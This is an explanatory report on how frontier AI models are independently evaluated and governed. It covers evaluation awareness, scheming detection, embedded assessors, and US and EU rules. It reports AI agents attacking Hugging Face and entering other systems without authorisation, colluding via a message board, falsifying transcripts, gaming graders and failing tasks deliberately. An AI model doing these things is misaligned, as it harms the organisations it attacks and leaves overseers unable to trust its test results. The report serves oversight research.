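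Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* had made a more ambitious argument on 5 July 2026, three days before the agents regained their internet access. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Testers will miss a scheming model if it avoids misbehaving where people would notice and they do not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A half-trained version may be clumsier or reason more openly, so testers who examine it might catch a tendency that later training hides.

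Apollo thinks it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face described their plans fairly openly in their reasoning, so they are not an example. The incident is good evidence for testing earlier, but weak evidence on whether training can hide a bad tendency.

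Late testing is more misleading when the developer controls the pass criterion, because a developer that sees bad behaviour during training can change the training and test again. Each change may be sensible, but suppose none of them removes a harmful tendency that the test misses one time in ten. After ten rounds, there is a 65% chance that the model has passed at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer that stops at the first pass can truthfully report that its final model passed. An independent body that tested only this model would be misled too, so Apollo wants outsiders to see a record of what the developer observed in training and how it responded.

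Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But others have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI had earlier proposed testing at intervals, for example when a model in training exceeds the best existing ones or when a released model gains new tools. OpenAI now plans to test models' behaviour throughout development and use, including models it uses only internally or to train other models. It is also defining how bad misbehaviour in training must be before staff step in, which is another pass criterion the company sets for itself.

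### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test is meant to predict what a model will do in real use. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to testers and act differently after release.

Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models speculated about what the grader wanted and searched for files such as "grader.py". These rates depend heavily on the test. In March 2025, Apollo, which Hobbhahn runs, had published a note whose title said that Sonnet 3.7 "(often)" knows when it is being evaluated.

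Awareness of being tested also changes how models behave. Hobbhahn reported that models secretly behaved harmfully more often when researchers removed this awareness, and less often when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass a limit that it would exceed in real use. Suppose a model causes harm in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 80 of 100 test runs as tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, and the model will pass a limit of 5%. If the testers discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but it mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the rate in the remaining 60 runs is 4%, and the model still passes.

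The correction depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that much of what researchers know about models deliberately doing badly in tests comes from reading the models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

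Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. The agents at OpenAI knew they were taking a test and behaved worse because of it. They seem to have acted on a belief about what the grader would reward. In a test of honesty, the same habit could produce impeccable behaviour. A tester would learn little from either result about what the model does when it thinks nobody is grading it.

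Some of the agents also tried to disguise what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so testers can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had altered the records its graders and monitors read, so the two findings may be about different records.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to examine what a test result proves about a model that may be reasoning strategically. A model that values successful misbehaviour at 1 and being caught in a test at −9 will misbehave only if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is below 10%. If it always puts that chance at 20%, it will behave well in real use as well as in tests. The danger arises when it can tell tests from real use, so making tests more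 realistic may do more good than making them harder.

An independent tester would face all of these problems, but the developer also trains the model. If the test is passed when the model rarely mentions being tested, the developer can pass it by training the model not to mention it. This might happen by accident. Apollo notes that a company that keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking examples ends up doing something close to training the model to hide its reasoning.

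### Tests that no longer measure the difference

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a developer's rules required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, it could cite the 16-hour estimate to continue without them, and a critic could object that the horizon might be as long as 55 hours. METR has no stake in Anthropic's sales, but even an independent evaluator can narrow the interval only by using more long tasks.

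A test can also become saturated without anyone noticing. If the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks are all impossible, the highest score possible without cheating is about 78%. A model that scored 74% would seem to have plenty of room for improvement, even though it had solved 95% of the solvable tasks. Cheating can also make scores too high. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI's grader would have accepted the answers that agents got by cheating. If so, a high score would not have proved that a model could do the work.

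Writing better tests takes time, and Axios reports that fast development and expensive computing are putting pressure on the people who write them. Checking the results is expensive too. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse a single incident.

Saturation gives more discretion to whoever sets the pass criterion. Once models score too high for a test to be informative, the developer chooses what to use instead, as Anthropic did when it relied on a survey of 16 employees. A developer can also add harder tests, on which scores start again near zero. Google had good reason to add harder cyber tests for Gemini 3 Pro, but a company that chooses new tests after seeing a worrying result can make the same model look much safer.

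An independent body could instead decide in advance to treat a model as over the threshold once the test is saturated, until someone produces better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to do something similar with biological risk in 2025, but either company can choose differently next time.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Completing a dangerous task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but failing does not show that it can't. The model may have needed better tools, better prompts or more attempts, the task may have been broken, or the model may have failed on purpose.

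The attack on Hugging Face suggests that testing one agent at a time may also underestimate what many agents can do together. OpenAI had meant to test each agent separately. Once the agents could communicate, they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think none could have reached alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the group. An attacker who can pay for hundreds of agents could also let them work together.

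Longer reasoning changed the agents' behaviour as well as their results. OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. A tester who could not let them reason for as long might have seen weaker hacking and better behaviour, and would have been wrong to assume that either would hold with longer reasoning.

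Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Most agents never joined the message board, and some found it but refused to take part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were no more than 3.5% of them. If each agent had a 3.5% chance of attacking, a tester who ran 20 agents would have about an even chance of seeing no attack.

Control of the pass criterion probably causes the most harm here, because the criterion determines who has to prove what. If a company treats a model's failure to show a dangerous capability as evidence of safety, the company benefits from doing less elicitation. Requiring evidence of thorough elicitation before a failure could count would reverse that incentive. An independent body would have no commercial reason to stop early, but it might still do a worse job than the developer. IAPS finds that outside testers, including METR,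 Apollo and the American government's testing centre, lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. Even an unbiased tester can miss a dangerous capability when rushed.

### When imperfect tests are good enough

An imperfect test can support a decision if the margin is wide. In the first section's example, better elicitation pushed a score of 38 past the limit of 50. A model that had scored 4 would have stayed below the limit even if better elicitation had multiplied its score by ten, so evaluators could decide that it was below the limit without settling every dispute about prompts and attempts.

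Agreement between different tests helps too. Epoch AI lists five cyber benchmarks that agreed before the attack on Hugging Face, and their shared conclusion would have been wrong only if all five had erred in the same direction. These results informed decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to limit who could use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Epoch AI thinks the models had probably done more good than harm to cybersecurity so far, largely because of those limits.

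But the different kinds of evidence must not share a weakness. If three methods each miss a danger 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three depend on the model writing down its true reasoning, they may fail together, missing the danger as much as 20% of the time.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests how to combine evidence about whether a model would undermine its developer's controls. The developer should be able to show that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that staff would notice if the model reasoned about doing so. OpenAI could not have shown two of these things for its research model, because training had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions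 and agents had already compromised the company's internal systems. Even if the model had passed a test of its behaviour, these two facts would have contradicted the result.

The defence works best for models far from a threshold, which the leading models no longer are. Anthropic's 2026 judgements on novel biological weapons and on the speed of its research were both close calls. In such cases the evidence can support either verdict, so whoever controls the pass criterion decides the outcome.

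## OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. These embedded assessors can examine things that a test of the finished product misses, such as how a model behaved in training and whether the company's monitors work. OpenAI signed up its first four assessors in November, on considerably narrower terms than it had promised.

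### From short tests to work inside the company

At first, outside assessors tested nearly finished models over the internet, much as a paying customer would use them. OpenAI gradually let them see more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo Research have been able to read models' reasoning during evaluations since GPT-5.

One of Apollo's tests illustrates why this helps. To see whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose, Apollo led it to believe that a high score might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The comparison runs contained no such signs. Someone who saw only the answers would have found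 the result more reassuring than it was.

A model's reasoning does not show whether the developer's monitors cover all its internal agents or whether staff act on the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR first examined such questions from inside a developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved or inspect infrastructure data directly.

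In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

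Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September and promised to provide it too. At the end of the month, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

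OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a significant breach of trust and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations. OpenAI did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

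The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

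Balesni had been negotiating an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and had been discussing it with OpenAI's executives and board members. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang had opened a sensitive email to an executive whose inbox she could see because she had once helped with recruiting. She says that she opened it by accident, reported it within minutes, and had already asked IT to remove her access.

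Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not described the violations. An employee can mishandle secrets while doing a legitimate job, and OpenAI may be withholding details to avoid revealing more of those secrets. But its silence is a problem for embedded assessment even if it was right to dismiss all three. Assessors depend on employees to point out what is missing from the documents, and employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will find it safest to say little.

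The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it among the assessors it announced six weeks later. It was less clear how much access the assessors would get.

### What the four assessors will study

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task.

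Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims that Apollo had earlier argued every developer should be able to make. The claims concern training, test results, internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, some of the training data, and records of what its monitors flagged. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three claims.

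METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its attempts, and choose which problems to pursue. OpenAI wants METR to find failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This addresses a gap, because the behaviour that ended in the Hugging Face attack first appeared during training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

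Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can access a handful of models with their unedited reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce plans to publish a report, and OpenAI intends to give it broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

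Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the work gives the public less of an independent check than a report written for outsiders would.

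Apollo's assessment involves much more work than earlier ones. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time for four months, they will do about 100 person-weeks of work. METR put in three person-weeks on its first pilot at Anthropic in March, and about 28 on its later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

### How a finding reaches the public

If an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, several rules affect whether the public finds out.

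OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can also ask to talk to people not on the list.

Even if the engineer is on the list, Apollo cannot publish what it heard on that basis alone. It must either establish the fact independently, for instance from the monitor's records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

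An attestation protects OpenAI against an engineer's mistake and, unlike an anonymous remark, puts the company on record. But to request one, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI might easily guess who had mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an employee might well avoid that risk. The list could also protect employees, however. The three dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and someone on an approved list at least knows that talking to Apollo is allowed.

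OpenAI may then ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its report, including evidence for a conclusion. It may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These two reasons can be hard to tell apart, since a fact such as the number of days a monitor was off may be both confidential and embarrassing. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, a right it calls "meta-transparency". In METR's four-company report, by contrast, readers could not see where companies had removed details.

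Transluce has a similar right, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce had found the danger beforehand under these terms, it could not have published its results.

Transluce could have warned the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may matter more than the public report, because committee members can press executives who would rather ignore a finding. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so sending it the findings does not inform an outside authority.

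OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and time for responsible disclosure, which normally means letting a company fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Charnock and colleagues recommend considering cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors may work after an assignment, to keep them from taking trade secrets to a competitor. A ban on joining the assessed company would instead reduce bias, since assessors who hope to work there have a reason to judge it leniently.

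### The distance from the promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In her view, talking to employees helps assessors discover their blind spots. An assessor who can examine only what OpenAI selects may answer the agreed question well without learning that a different question was more important.

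Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge of 12 September. Transluce, which has an incentive to present its access favourably, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

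OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply is largely true. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company that has never hosted outsiders in this way can reasonably begin with narrow questions, especially when it admits four organisations at once.

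Altman promised access like an employee's, not compliance with a standard, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. The promise is somewhat ambiguous, because few employees see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing assessors' access with that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. An alignment researcher who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to Slack would struggle to do the job. The pilots could still lead to the access Altman promised, but as of early December they had not.

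### How the terms compare with what assessors asked for

Apollo Research set out its criteria for embedded evaluations six weeks before announcing the pilot. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results.

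The pilot follows this method. Apollo can publish its conclusions and has a substantial team, so the pilot largely meets Apollo's conditions on reporting and probably those on resources, but it falls short on access. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", whereas the pilot gives it access within agreed limits. Apollo appears to recognise the difference, since it calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

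The claims may be the most important part, because an outside organisation wrote all four and will judge whether the evidence supports them, whereas OpenAI normally writes the standard by which it judges its models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) has since proposed six more claims about monitors. The first is that monitors cover every internal use of a model. OpenAI could not truthfully have made that claim in July, because its monitors did not cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. An assessor could have discovered this by comparing a list of internal uses with a list of monitored ones, without predicting the attack.

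Anthropic allowed outside assessors more access. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

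| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge |
| Access | Equal to that of staff doing similar work | Selected models, records and employees | Selected models, tests and documents | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
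| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Results of its risk assessments |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only; assessor discloses important redactions | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce may disclose an important effect | Certain sensitive information |

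METR published its conclusion that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which an assessor under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do. METR had generous access, but the public saw little of the evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants. He also thinks that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

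METR's willingness to publish unwelcome conclusions is some evidence against the charge that these ties have compromised it. The objection about its lack of authority is stronger and applies equally to OpenAI's assessors. An AI company can decline to renew a voluntary agreement after a bad report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. More assessors would make Anthropic less dependent on METR and its social circle. But Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those customers could hurt Accenture as well as Anthropic. By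 comparison, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A well-placed assessor can still find a serious problem and see the company do nothing about it. To learn how often this happens, researchers at Harvard University's Belfer Center examined 449 evaluation reports for their paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those as significant risks.

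Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only 25 of the 179. No such response was found for the other 154, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

The study shows that outsiders can rarely confirm that a warning led to a change, and the true share of warnings that did is probably higher than 14%. The researchers counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. If a developer repaired a flaw and then wrote only that its next model had better safeguards, they would have recorded no response. Companies may also have had good reasons to reject some findings, so they did not necessarily ignore the other 86% of the warnings.

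It also covers the period before the autumn's agreements, when most assessors worked from outside. Embedded assessors should get a response more easily, because they can show a flaw directly to the people who can fix it and later check whether the fix works. Yet the terms that Transluce lists do not require OpenAI to respond to its findings. Charnock and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Belfer study, recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the response. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report its progress. OpenAI could do this and still make the final decision on every release, but it would have to explain publicly any decision not to fix a problem.

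## What laws, government testers and the White House accord require

Governments can sometimes make a developer act on an unwelcome finding, whereas embedded assessors can only publish it. By December 2026, the largest developers were subject to laws in three American states and the European Union, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The laws and the accord differ in how many of the developer's four jobs (writing the standard, running the tests, judging the results and deciding on release) they give to someone else, and in what happens to a company that fails.

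### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The framework must address catastrophes that the law defines, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

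The company still chooses the thresholds, tests and pass criteria, and it judges the results. It must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. California's law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework and to avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex therefore depended on the meaning of OpenAI's own wording, not on whether the model was safe.

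The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers a weak deterrent for a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. The equivalent fine for a person with $730,000 would be one dollar. A lawsuit can also hurt a company by forcing it to hand over documents and by alarming customers, so the deterrent is stronger than the fine alone. But a company that expects to earn billions from a model is unlikely to delay it for fear of the fine.

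New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A shorter deadline helps only once the company has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

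Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to records could discover that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run, which a reader of system cards could not. But if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a vague one, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, will pass easily.

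Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing technical standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. The history of biology tests supports him, since a law written in 2023 might have required multiple-choice tests on which models outscored experts two years later. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but objects that the companies subject to them should not either. Ball's argument is a good reason not to put particular tests into a statute, but it does not show that the developer should also decide whether it has passed.

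The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A recognised way to show compliance is to follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the act.

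The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This requirement is probably why OpenAI covers manipulation in the document it wrote for the new laws. Each signatory still writes its own framework, sets its own risk levels and decides which level is acceptable.

The company runs most of the tests. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It then sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, which can see more than the public and may disagree with the company's conclusion.

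The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, roughly the annual rate Gallagher gave for Anthropic in early 2026, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Under the act's timetable, companies had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026.

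### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. A company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

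The accord calls on companies to stop their models from hacking into systems or gaining access in other unintended ways. Signatories besides OpenAI have had this problem too. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

The original text contained no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

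Each company chooses its own auditor, and presumably pays it. Because the deadline for choosing an auditor comes first, a company may choose one a month before it settles the standards the auditor will use. The White House called these "minimum internal standards", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the rules may become more uniform. For now, two auditors could check quite different controls and both report that the controls work.

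The auditor's task is also limited. The auditor could confirm that a company ran its biology tests and that a monitor covered all the agents it was meant to cover, but the company would still decide how much biological ability is too much.

The commitments that the White House published in December don't require companies to release their auditors' findings, and Stan notes that there is no set date by which auditors must finish. The public may therefore learn only that a company has hired an auditor. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

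The board committee is the most useful part of the accord. At Anthropic, for example, the board normally learns of a release decision from the executives who made it. An auditor who reports to independent directors can tell them about a failure that executives would prefer to play down. But directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a committee that receives a bad report does not have to tell anyone outside the company. The accord may make more difference at Meta and xAI, which had much weaker records on risk assessment than Anthropic and OpenAI.

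### What government testers can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models and safeguards that developers agree to show it. UK AISI works similarly. Both can find dangers that a company has missed, and they do not depend on its sales, but neither has legal power to block a release.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a larger part in testing AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted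 partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

Under this order, the government sets the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it, which developers otherwise do themselves. But participation is voluntary, and reaching the threshold gives the government early access to the model rather than triggering a ban. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

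In early August, the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework to carry out the order, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House decided not to publish it. In September, a coalition of groups asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules for frontier AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

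Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models on it, so keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike without knowing who may take part, how long reviews last and what the government may ask for. A secret framework therefore leaves less of the judgement to the developer but does not make developers easier to compare.

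### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing requirement, his administration imposed one on Anthropic alone. On 9 June, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

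According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no earlier government action had caused a company to withdraw a model from the public. Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, and the government overruled it within three days.

#### The legal basis

The government used export law, not a law about AI safety. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public. The Miami Herald reported that the government's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

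Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, although the letter restricted all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Both provisions require an export, and it is doubtful that one occurred. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, but the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough.

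Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the same export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the original code from it.

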